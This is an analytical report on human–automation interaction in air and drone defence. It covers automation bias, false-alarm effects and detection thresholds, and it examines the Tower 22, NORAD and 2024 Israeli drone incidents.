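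Experienced professionals also miss automation failures. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and others, airline pilots missed more than half of the failures that the experimenters had planted. Adding a second person may not help. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person student crews made about as many of these errors as students working alone. Those crews were strangers doing an unfamiliar task, and an experienced watch team may share the checking better. Still, the result is a reason not to count two people at the console as two independent checks.

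The best recent evidence from a military population concerns commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft, often partly hidden, was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

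Across all the easier trials with algorithmic advice, including those in which the advice was correct, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice rounds, the figures were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had been told that the adviser was thoroughly tested, while this made almost no difference to members of the public.

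The study also reports that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These figures are hard to interpret because the 44% seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The calculation used 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easy trials with algorithmic advice that the design would have produced. Kahn and colleagues also warn that sticking with an answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the algorithm.

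It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and had more military training than the public, but they also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, and none was yet an officer. More importantly for a watch team, the experiment measured whether people changed their judgement, not how quickly they reached it. It also could not test omission errors, because participants had no chance to act on something the adviser had missed. A cadet who is good at rejecting bad advice might still be slow to notice a track that produced no alert.

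### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Experiments so far suggest that automation improves performance while it works but makes people worse at coping when it stops. A 2014 meta-analysis tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Automation counted as higher in degree if it did more of a given function or took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information.

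The experiments measured very different things, so the analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A tau of +1 means scores always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means they always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
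| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine work and somewhat less effort, but with poorer awareness and recovery. However, of the 11 experiments on awareness, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. The degree of automation correlated at +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The second figure comes from six experiments at most, but it has a plausible explanation. Choosing an action forces a person to work out what the situation means, and someone who only approves choices can skip that work. By this reasoning, a radar that displays and labels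 tracks carries less risk than a system that also proposes a weapon for each one.

These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, so no one can convert a tau of −0.34 into seconds and subtract it from a time budget. All but four of the experiments used students as participants. The analysis found no sign that experts avoided the trade-off, but with so few experiments on experts, it could easily have missed a difference.

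In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for the predicted trade-off with experienced operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and did not find it. In a separate reply to Kaber, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results cannot reliably predict how people will perform in them. Other researchers objected that the simulator study used an unsuitable form of automation, had no measure of routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They also noted that the operators' own ratings did support the trade-off.

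In other recent research on control rooms, the combined performance of operator and machine rose with the degree of automation when the automation was reliable. Human intervention can add delay or mistakes when the automation is reliable. The meta-analysis found the same for routine work. The two bodies of research conflict only over what happens after a failure.

Nuclear crews and laboratory participants probably respond differently partly because nuclear crews have more to fall back on. They train for equipment failures, follow written procedures, and have several people and many independent instruments, while laboratory participants usually have an hour or so of practice and one screen. A large air-defence centre with several radars and a full crew is closer to the nuclear control room. One soldier watching one display at a small outpost is closer to the laboratory, so the more pessimistic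 laboratory result is the safer guide there.

Whether automation shortens responses overall then depends on how often it fails. Suppose it cuts the usual response from 80 seconds to 50 but lengthens the response to 200 seconds when it misses something. It saves time on average if it fails in fewer than one case in five. With a deadline of 160 seconds, however, both 80 and 50 are fast enough and 200 is too slow. In war the failure rate can also rise, because an enemy who learns which drones the classifier misses will send more of them.

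### Recovering awareness after an interruption

Even an attentive operator can lose track of a situation by looking away. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, studied this problem in air-warfare monitoring, where an operator watches aircraft on a map for signs of threat, such as turning inbound, speeding up, leaving an air lane or switching on a fire-control radar. They divide recovery into four stages. Before the interruption, the operator prepares if possible, for example by making a note. Afterwards, the operator must remember what they were doing, find out what has changed, and work out what the changes mean and how to respond.

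Finding the changes is harder than most people expect. The map shows where every aircraft is now, but the operator has to remember where each one was, and people remember little of a display beyond the part they were using. If several similar symbols have moved, the operator must also work out which is which. In one laboratory experiment that St. John and Smallman describe, participants with only the map missed up to 48% of the significant changes during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds, and 30% even when they were watching continuously. Replaying the missed period at high speed was worse than no help, because participants still had to spot the changes themselves and could not watch the live picture during the replay.

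A telephone call for authorisation can itself interrupt the operator for about 30 to 120 seconds and take their eyes off the screen. While they describe one drone to the duty officer, a second may appear or the first may turn.

A change of watch makes this problem harder. The relieving operator has no memory of the earlier picture to compare with the present one and depends on what the outgoing operator thinks to mention. An outgoing operator who has dismissed a track as a bird may not mention it.

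St. John and Smallman report miss rates but not recovery times. The best measurements of recovery time come from research on automated cars, where drivers must sometimes take back control at short notice. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers first intervened an average of about 2.7 seconds after the takeover request, or after the event that called for it. Averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Regaining full control takes much longer. In a driving-simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a handover.

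Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured more directly how long people take to regain awareness. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but judgements of speed, which people need to anticipate what will happen next, were still improving at 20 seconds.

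Recovery may well take longer in air defence than on a motorway, because the operator has a less familiar picture and must judge an object they cannot see directly. A radar that displays speed and heading as numbers would shorten part of that work. A driver deals with familiar objects at close range and usually hears a loud request to take over. Without such an obvious cue, drivers can respond far worse. In two simulator experiments with 24 and 27 participants, they responded quickly to a stop sign, a pedestrian or a braking car but often failed to react when the automation itself failed.

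Even a recovery time of 20 seconds can matter a great deal when little time is available. In the earlier example, the crew took a median of 80 seconds to notice and check a track. If the crew first needs 20 seconds to regain situational awareness each time, the share of late warnings against a Shahed detected at 12 km rises from 19% to 24%. Against the faster Geran-3, which leaves the crew only 51 seconds, it rises from 71% to 88%.

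## False alarms and unidentified tracks: how poor alerts slow verification

Operators also slow down because they have learned to expect false alarms. Most alerts at a quiet base come from birds, weather or friendly aircraft. At Tower 22 and in Israel, operators dismissed hostile drones as birds.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a site sees 500 harmless tracks a day and one hostile drone every ten days. Its system flags 95% of hostile drones and 1% of harmless tracks. In ten days it gives 50 false alerts and, on average, 0.95 real ones. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be real:

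positive predictive value = real alerts ÷ (real alerts + false alerts) = 0.95 ÷ 50.95 = 1.9%

The system classifies 99% of tracks correctly, yet more than 98% of its alerts are false because hostile drones are so rare. Before the system classifies a track, the odds that the track is hostile are 1 to 5,000. The system is 95 times as likely to flag a hostile drone as a harmless track, so an alert raises the odds to about 1 to 53. The alert is strong evidence, but the operator still needs much more evidence before firing.

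*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value, meaning that only a small share of their alerts are real. That share can change overnight with the same equipment. If 20 hostile drones came to the site in one day, about 19 of its 24 alerts would be real, but months of false alerts would have left the operator poorly prepared for that day.

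Nuisance and false alerts are common in civil air traffic control. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of the alerts warning en-route controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African control system had produced over 11 months and judged 313 of them false.

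### What changing the threshold does

With signal detection theory, one can calculate how many false alerts a stricter threshold prevents and how many more drones it misses. The theory assumes that the system scores each track and flags those above the threshold. The scores of harmless tracks and hostile drones form two overlapping bell curves, with centres about four standard deviations apart in the example. Only the threshold changes in the table.

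| Harmless tracks flagged | Hostile drones flagged | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Hostile drones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 25 a day | 0.4% | 1 in 1,000 days |
| 1% | 95% | 5 a day | 1.9% | 1 in 200 days |
| 0.1% | 81% | 1 every 2 days | 14% | 1 in 53 days |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 every 20 days | 55% | 1 in 25 days |

The site would have to let 40% of hostile drones pass without an alert for even half of its alerts to be real. Only a better sensor or classifier could reduce both false alarms and missed drones, because it would move the two curves further apart.

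False alerts add little work at this site. If a check takes 90 seconds, five false alerts a day take less than eight minutes and 25 take less than 40 minutes, although a flock of geese could still create a queue of alerts. A bigger problem is that the operator comes to expect alerts to be false. In six months of daily eight-hour watches, one operator would receive about 300 false alerts and six real ones. Ordering everyone to take cover at each alert would make checks unnecessary, but the whole base would take shelter five times a day.

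### The cry-wolf effect

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for false alarms making people respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 students who were doing a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach.

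Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true, answering a random quarter of them is correct 62.5% of the time, while ignoring them all is correct 75% of the time but misses every real emergency. When a miss does far more harm than a wasted response, as it does at a base under threat, the best policy is to answer every alarm.

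In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested a wider range of positive predictive values (the share of alarms that are true), from 10% to 90%. They varied this share by changing only how often real faults occurred, keeping the alarm system equally sensitive in every condition. Students did mental arithmetic while supervising quality control in a simulated chemical plant, and had five seconds to respond to each alarm. By the second half of the experiment, they answered nearly all alarms when at least 70% were true, but only about 16% of alarms when 10% were true.

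Individual responses varied widely around that average. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered virtually all of them. A commander therefore cannot assume that two operators with the same equipment and history of false alerts will respond to the next alert in the same way.

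False alarms also slow down the people who do respond. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of an experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Some worked without help, and others had an aid that spoke a warning. One version of the aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms, and a third gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

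| Aid | Average time to respond to a fault |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 s |

Students with the aid prone to false alarms took more than twice as long as students with no aid. They were slow even when the alarm was correct, probably because they were rechecking the gauge. They also kept the target centred less well than students with the perfect aid, including when the alarm was silent, so the false alarms also drew their attention away from this other task.

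Differences of about a second on a laboratory gauge do not show how many seconds an air-defence crew would lose, but a similar proportional effect would matter. In the earlier example of a drone detected at 12 km, doubling the crew's median time for noticing and checking made half the warnings come too late.

In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when it was less than about 70% reliable. Both imperfect aids in the gauge experiment were right 60% of the time. People did worse with the one prone to false alarms, as the estimate predicts, but with the one prone to misses, their response times were about the same as without an aid.

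The 70% figure is of little use to a base commander, however, because reliability in these experiments generally means the share of the aid's classifications that are correct. By that measure, the system at the illustrative site scores 99%, well above the threshold, although fewer than 2% of its alerts are real. A system that never flagged anything would score 99.98%. When real events are as rare as hostile drones, the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are real) and the miss rate are more informative.

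### When operators adapt sensibly

The cry-wolf effect is much weaker when people can check an alarm quickly. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let students call up an image that always showed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds. The students ignored very few alarms. Even when only 10% were true, they checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference.

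Some students checked less when they were given a third task. When 10% of alarms were true, three of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten alarms. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. An operator with a good camera and nothing else to do may therefore keep checking conscientiously for a long time, but may stop when the radio is busy. The students also had the advantage of an image that was never ambiguous, which is rare at a base. A camera pointed at a small object several kilometres away at night may show only a dot.

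Professionals in real control rooms also seem to cope with many false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly. Controllers often began to act before the alert, which suggests that they were following the traffic themselves and used the alert as a backup.

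The evidence from controllers is the best here that false alarms need not slow people down, because it comes from trained staff doing their ordinary work. It probably does not apply to a small base at night. More than half of the controllers' alerts were true, well above the share at which laboratory participants slowed down. Controllers also handle traffic continuously, whereas a base operator may have no other reason to look at a particular track.

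Some false alarms may be worth accepting. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, studied imperfect cockpit alerts and concluded that misses were serious enough to justify more false alarms. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the concurrent task. The illustrative site has a far higher ratio, about 1,000 false alerts for every missed drone.

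Designers therefore need to know how reliably operators will check alerts before choosing a threshold. In the table, the looser setting flags 95% of hostile drones and produces five false alerts a day, while the stricter setting flags 81% and produces one false alert every two days. Suppose operators check every alert in time at the stricter setting. The looser setting then catches more drones only if operators check more than about 85% of its alerts in time. If they check 70%, they check 67% of hostile drones in time, compared with 81% at the stricter setting.

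### What filters remove from the screen

Filtering reduces false alerts by discarding echoes before they become tracks. Many radars reject slow echoes because waves, rain and birds would otherwise crowd the display. The same filter can remove a drifting balloon or a slow drone. The operator then has nothing to verify and may assume the airspace is clear.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, changed its radar filters in February 2023 after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. A US aircraft shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February. The following week, fighters shot down three smaller objects in three days, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, told reporters on 12 February that radars use "velocity gates" to filter out slow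 clutter and that NORAD had adjusted some of them to see smaller objects better (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, briefing transcript, 2023).

Until then, NORAD had set up its sensors mainly for long-range aircraft and cruise missiles, Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier told Canadian members of parliament in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He thought adjusting them had probably allowed NORAD to detect the later objects, but warned that it could also produce more false contacts from birds and windblown dust.

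Besides the change to the filters, VanHerck mentioned a heightened state of alert, and General Wayne Eyre, then head of Canada's armed forces, said that radar operators had begun to focus more on smaller objects, according to openparliament.ca (2023). Nobody has separated the effect of the new settings from the effect of closer attention. President Biden said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response to Recent Aerial* (2023). Similar objects had probably crossed the continent before without anyone noticing.

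A filter that discards a usable echo causes an automation-induced delay, since a different setting would have allowed a faster response with the same sensor data. Whoever set the filter may have made the mistake long before the operator came on watch. A reporter asked VanHerck why NORAD had not changed the gates in August 2022, when the administration briefed Congress on Chinese balloons. He replied that NORAD had not seen a need. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense on the same conference call, added that analysts had understood much of the intelligence on earlier balloons only in retrospect.

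A slow object could be hard to identify even after it was detected. On 11 February, NORAD picked up a contact about 70 miles north of the US border at 4:45 pm Eastern time and sent fighters from Portland, Oregon. The object entered US airspace at 6:00 pm. The fighters arrived at 7:04 pm, with less than 45 minutes of light left and no data link to show them the ground radar picture. The pilots could not find the object, and the radar operators lost track of it at sunset.

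Several hours later, NORAD detected an intermittent contact farther east, as it approached Wisconsin. VanHerck thought this was likely the same object but had not confirmed it. A fighter shot it down over Lake Huron the next day. Distance, darkness and the missing data link explain most of this delay, and VanHerck's account does not suggest that an operator was inattentive. Pilots also had to wait for daylight to identify another small object in the region of Alaska and the Yukon, according to evidence published by openparliament.ca.

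The new settings probably led to false alerts. Four days after the last shootdown, Biden said the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. He had ordered the shootdowns because the objects endangered airliners and he could not rule out surveillance. If the intelligence assessment was right, the three objects NORAD detected were real but not hostile. Biden promised clearer rules for telling dangerous objects from harmless ones, and an up-to-date inventory of unmanned objects above the United States. The inventory would let operators rule out many tracks without sending a fighter.

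### When verification never reaches an answer

Some investigations never establish what was in the sky. On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport suspended operations for several hours after reports of unidentified objects near the runway. *Danish Investigation Finds No Proof Drones Caused Copenhagen Airport Shutdown* (McNabb, 2026) reports that Danish police investigated for nine months but could neither confirm nor rule out drones. They closed the case without naming a suspect.

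The airport could stop flights without proof of a drone, just as a base can order people to shelter, but it is hard to decide when to resume without it. Denmark received similar reports from other airports and from military sites in the same period, but a government can hardly hold another state responsible for a drone if it cannot confirm that the drone existed. McNabb attributes such cases largely to a lack of sensors, noting that many airports have limited coverage or separate systems that do not share data. If that was the problem in Copenhagen, automation did not cause the delay, and more automation might have shortened it.

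Even with a detection system, it can remain unclear whether a drone was present. The UK Airprox Board's *Assessment Summary Sheet* (2026), which assesses reported near misses in British airspace, includes two cases in which pilots reported drones that airport equipment had not detected. On 22 May, the captain of an Airbus A320 approaching Gatwick reported seeing a large drone with four propellers pass an estimated 10 to 20 metres ahead. Airfield staff later told the crew that the detection device had found nothing, but the captain remained certain. On 6 June, the pilot of a Boeing 787 taking off from Heathrow reported a white, football-sized drone hovering close to the wing. Nobody in the tower saw it, and the detection system gave no alert.

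Either the equipment missed two drones or two pilots misidentified something at high speed. The Board placed both incidents in its most serious risk category and did not treat the lack of a detection as proof that no drones were there. Controllers at Gatwick stopped traffic while they assessed the threat and resumed it about ten minutes later. They still had no firm answer, but they had limited the delay.

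A second witness can help verify a report. On 8 June, a crew leaving Heathrow reported a drone at about 5,500 feet, and controllers warned the aircraft behind. The second crew saw it in the same place and described it similarly, but a third crew saw nothing.

### How to judge an AI drone classifier

AI classifiers that combine radar, cameras and microphones automatically check one sensor's detections against another's. Suppose the illustrative site adds a camera classifier that confirms 90% of the hostile drones and 5% of the harmless tracks that the radar flags. If the system alerts only when both sensors flag a track, false alerts fall from five a day to one every four days, and the positive predictive value rises from 1.9% to about 25%. However, the system also misses more hostile drones, 14.5% instead of 5%.

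The calculation assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. However, a large bird gliding steadily may look like a drone to both, and an attacker may choose a night when fog blocks the camera's view. In either case, the gain would be smaller. A designer could instead have the system alert when either sensor flags a track, which would miss fewer drones but produce more false alerts.

Accuracy figures from a balanced test can greatly overstate the share of alerts that will be real in use. Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 recordings of drones and 1,000 of birds, and it flags 95% of the drones and 1% of the birds. In the test, 99% of its alerts are real. At a site with 500 harmless tracks a day and one hostile drone every ten days, only 1.9% would be. A buyer therefore needs to know the number of false alerts per day at a site with birds, weather and air traffic similar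 to those at the buyer's own site.

Testers have to measure the miss rate separately, because operators usually do not learn of drones that nobody saw. They cannot use the Gatwick and Heathrow reports for this, since no one knows for certain what the pilots saw. Testers have to fly many drones of their own at known times and places, because a system that misses one drone in eight would still detect all of 20 test drones about 7% of the time.

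A classifier that never mistook a bird for a drone would still raise false alarms over harmless drones. McNabb notes that current technology can often detect a drone but cannot always tell an authorised flight from a malicious or reckless one. If five of the site's 500 harmless tracks each day were hobby or commercial drones, a perfect drone detector would flag all five. With one hostile drone every ten days, its positive predictive value would be 2%, almost the same as before. To improve on that, the operator would need to know which flights had permission.

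## Drone attacks on bases and cities: alerts that were not checked in time

Tower 22, the outpost in Jordan where a drone killed three US soldiers on 28 January 2024, housed about 350 troops and supplied another American base across the border in Syria. Schmitt's *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* reports that the Pentagon counted at least 165 attacks on US forces in the region between October 2023 and the end of January, and that the Tower 22 strike was the only one in Jordan. Soldiers at the base had nevertheless grown uneasy, because a drone had come down outside the perimeter in October and in the following weeks they saw small reconnaissance drones nearby but struggled to detect or disable them.

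### Tower 22, minute by minute

The Army's investigation runs to more than 4,500 pages, over half of which the Army withheld. Stars and Stripes reports the sequence of events that investigators established.

Just after 4 am, about 90 minutes before the strike, the watch team in the base's operations centre received an intelligence report that a Telegram channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. The base's second-in-command told the team to stay vigilant.

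At 5:30, the team was watching a US surveillance drone return. A minute later, the radar screen pinged and showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team kept watching the US drone as it came in to land, and a powerful camera that might have identified the object stayed pointed at the drone. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered the base to take cover.

At 5:35, people heard a low whirring like a lawn mower, and the drone exploded in the living quarters. A leader burst into the operations centre and screamed, "How did you guys not see it?" The order to take cover went out only after that, and soldiers ran barefoot to the bunkers while debris fell around them.

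The crew told investigators that they had not seen a drone on their screens. They described two objects that they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. If one of these was the drone, the crew saw it but misjudged what it was or how soon it would arrive. An object flying at 150 km/h covers ten kilometres in four minutes.

There was probably enough time for a warning, though not by a wide margin. The published times are only to the nearest minute, so the gap between ping and explosion could have been three to five minutes. The worked example of a drone detected at 12 km allowed 20 seconds to broadcast an order and 60 to reach shelter. If the same times applied at Tower 22, the watch had between 100 and 220 seconds to notice the object, check it and decide. The crew in the example, which took a median of 80 seconds to do this, would be too late between 10% and 39% of the time.

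But most of the base was asleep. If people needed two minutes to wake up and reach a bunker, the crew on watch had between 40 and 160 seconds to decide, and the same crew would be late between 19% and 81% of the time. If the crew had given the order at the ping, without checking it, sleepers would have had at least 160 seconds to wake up and reach a bunker. Investigators concluded that the attack was most likely preventable. These figures are consistent with that conclusion if the crew had been ready to order people to shelter on weak evidence.

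The intelligence report gave them a reason to do so. At the illustrative site with five false alerts a day, fewer than 2% of alerts were real. If intelligence raises the chance of an attack in the next 90 minutes to one in ten, an alert during that period has about a 23% chance of being real. A commander who sent everyone to shelter at each alert would do so for about three false alerts for every real one. A commander who only instructs a crew to stay vigilant has not told them to act on weaker evidence.

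### What slowed the watch

Investigators placed much of the blame on the operations centre's leaders and crews for their "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The equipment contributed to that failure because the radars did not classify drones. With the same radar data, the crews might have responded faster if the display had kept alerting them until someone checked the object, or if a camera had turned to it automatically. The automation therefore probably caused at least part of the delay.

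Crew members told investigators that watching the friendly drone land may have distracted them. Making one person responsible for every other track during a landing might also have helped. The camera would still have been pointing the wrong way, but that person could have asked for it to be turned. The militants may have timed the attack for the landing because they expected the base to have a limited view of other threats then.

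The effect of fatigue is harder to judge because nobody measured how much slower the night crew was than a rested one. The crew worked 12-hour shifts, which the Army later cut to eight, and investigators listed "cumulative exhaustion" among the causes. Their finding agrees with general research on long watches.

An enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge of the night shift, although leaders considered it the most likely time for an attack. Crew members did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions and were confused about their roles. This could explain hesitation over waking 350 people for something that might be a bird, but not why nobody examined the object with the camera. As far as the published findings show, using the camera did not require an officer's permission.

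Investigators also called the base's battle drills inadequate. Better drills could have saved time by settling in advance who gives the order and by getting people to the bunkers faster.

Four months before the attack, Army Central, the headquarters for Army forces in the Middle East, denied the base a system that could shoot down drones, because troops in the United States needed the only one available to prepare for deployment. The system would have been useful only after someone had recognised the drone as hostile. The base was also refused better radar, which might have helped troops recognise it. An airman who had served at Tower 22 told The Intercept that one of its existing radars, a TPS-75, was broken 80 percent of the time.

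The base had electronic warfare systems, which can disable a drone or push it off course, though issuing a warning did not require them. Before using them, the crew would have had to recognise the threat, and jamming during the landing might have endangered their own aircraft.

Investigators faulted Tower 22's leaders for failing to "visualize risk", but the commanders who had refused the equipment had also underestimated the danger. The Army told the family of one of the dead soldiers that four officers faced disciplinary action.

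### Conflicting accounts of the attack

The day after the strike, officials told Schmitt that the base had not immediately engaged the hostile drone because it had mistaken it for the returning American one. About a week later, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported an assessment that the drone had flown too low for the sensors. The full investigation replaced both accounts.

The remedy depends on which version is correct. If the drone was mistaken for a friendly one, crews need better ways to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. If it was not detected, they need better sensors. If the investigation's version is correct, someone needs to check unknown tracks while others are busy. That version deserves more weight than the earlier two, because officials had presented both as preliminary and investigators later questioned the crew. It also explains how the first account could have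 arisen, since the friendly drone was involved, but as a distraction.

The inquiry's file is not entirely consistent. One document in it states that no system gave warning of the attack. This may mean only that no system identified a hostile drone and sounded an alarm, which would be compatible with an unlabelled object on the radar. Outsiders cannot settle the point without the withheld pages.

Injury counts also differ, though all sources report three deaths. The Pentagon initially counted at least 40 injured and warned that more troops would probably report symptoms of brain injury. Stars and Stripes later reported more than 70, but the U.S. Army Reserve gave 47 in a later article, and so did KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* in 2026. Late diagnoses could explain much of the initial increase but not the lower figure that followed, so the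 sources probably count different kinds of injury or different groups of people.

### Three attacks on Israel in 2024

Israel had far more sensors and weapons than Tower 22 and could warn whole districts with sirens. In each of three attacks in 2024, its air force detected a drone at some point but did not sound sirens where the drone struck.

| Attack | What the radar showed | What the air force concluded | Casualties |
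|---|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv, 19 July | A track for about six minutes | Not a threat | 1 killed, about 10 injured |
| Golani training base, 13 October | A track that vanished half an hour before impact and briefly reappeared | Probably crashed | 4 killed, at least 58 wounded |
| Yavne, 9 December | An intermittent track | Suspicious, but possibly civilian | None |

These three cases are a small part of a long campaign. According to Ynet, Israel's enemies had launched about 1,200 drones at it by mid-October 2024, and 221 had struck its territory. The cases show how such failures can happen, but not how common they are, because the military has not published how many of the other hits involved a slow or mistaken operator.

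The drone that hit Tel Aviv was an Iranian-designed Samad-3 that the Houthis, an armed group backed by Iran, launched from Yemen. It struck an apartment building at 3:12 am, according to Zitun's *'Bad incident': IDF says drone detected but not shot down*. Lappin and Binnie's *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack* dates the strike to 19 June, but this must be a slip for July, because the air force briefing it describes took place on 22 July and other reports from the time give 19 July.

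Fabian (2024) reports in *IAF tracked drone that hit Tel Aviv for 6 minutes* that the air force followed the drone for about six minutes without classifying it as a threat. If the siren and the run to shelter took 80 seconds, as in the worked example, the operators had 280 seconds to notice the track, check it and decide. The crew in that example would need longer than that only about 6% of the time. More warning time would probably have changed little, because the operator either misjudged the drone or never considered whether it was a threat. In the nuclear regulator's terms, this was an error in the task itself rather than a lack of time.

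The military gave several possible reasons for the error. The operator either missed the blip or dismissed it after nine months of false ones, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals full story of how Houthi drone struck Tel Aviv* (2024). A second drone was approaching from the east at about the same time, and the air force shot it down. The Samad-3 came from the west, the direction from which most airliners approach Israel. But it flew much lower than an airliner, and an air force official told Lappin and Binnie that the service had expected attacks from the west.

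Earlier false blips may have led the operator to discount the real one, as in the cry-wolf effect, but a single incident cannot show whether this, distraction or the drone's misleading direction caused the mistake. The military regarded the mistake as one almost any operator could have made in the circumstances. If so, replacing the operator would have done little to prevent a similar mistake.

The air force's operators interpreted the radar data themselves to rule out harmless aircraft, birds and clouds. They did not rely on automatic classification, so no faulty label misled the operator. Interception and warning both depended on the operators' judgement, so one mistake stopped both. The Jerusalem Post also reported that the defence systems recognised the drone as a threat when it was five minutes away, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of sirens and the air force's statement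 that the drone was never classified as a threat.

The air force correctly identified the drone that killed four people at the Golani Brigade's training base near Binyamina as hostile, but then lost track of it. *Hezbollah UAV that killed 4 dropped off radar, then briefly reappeared* (Berman, 2024) reports that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah launched three drones alongside a rocket barrage. A navy vessel shot down one and the Iron Dome air-defence system another. Jets and helicopters pursued the third and fired at it twice, and electronic warfare failed to divert it. When it disappeared from radar, the air force assumed it had crashed.

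It was reasonable to guess that the drone had crashed, since aircraft had just fired on it, but radar also loses drones that fly low enough for hills or buildings to hide them. At 150 km/h, a lost drone could be anywhere within 25 km after ten minutes and within 75 km after half an hour. Warning everyone inside the larger circle would disturb a large part of the country, which helps to explain why it was attractive to presume a crash. The air force has since decided to treat a lost drone as still flying until there is evidence that it crashed.

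The drone reappeared on the radar for 60 to 90 seconds during that half-hour. Ynet reported that analysts later judged the track could have been a drone or a flock of birds, and that hundreds of other low-flying objects were in the air. In 44% to 64% of cases, an operator working at the pace of the crew in the worked example would not have finished noticing and checking the track before it vanished. Faster checking might have helped, as might a display that compared the new track with places the lost drone could have reached.

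Residents of Yokneam said they had seen the drone several minutes before impact and called the police, and that the air force replied that "everything is in order", according to Israel Hayom's *IDF launches inquiry after deadly UAV drone flies under the radar* (2024). According to Ynet's later account, a helicopter matching the description was flying in the same place and probably caused confusion. A follow-up call to ask about the aircraft's sound, size or direction might have distinguished the drone from the helicopter.

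Sirens had sounded in the Western Galilee at 6:50 pm, but none sounded at the base, where recruits were eating dinner when the drone hit the dining hall. Berman counted 58 wounded soldiers, while ABC News' *Israel faces a fierce and evasive foe in Hezbollah's drones* reported 67 wounded. Israel Hayom's total of 67 included the four dead, so at least part of the difference comes from whether the dead were counted.

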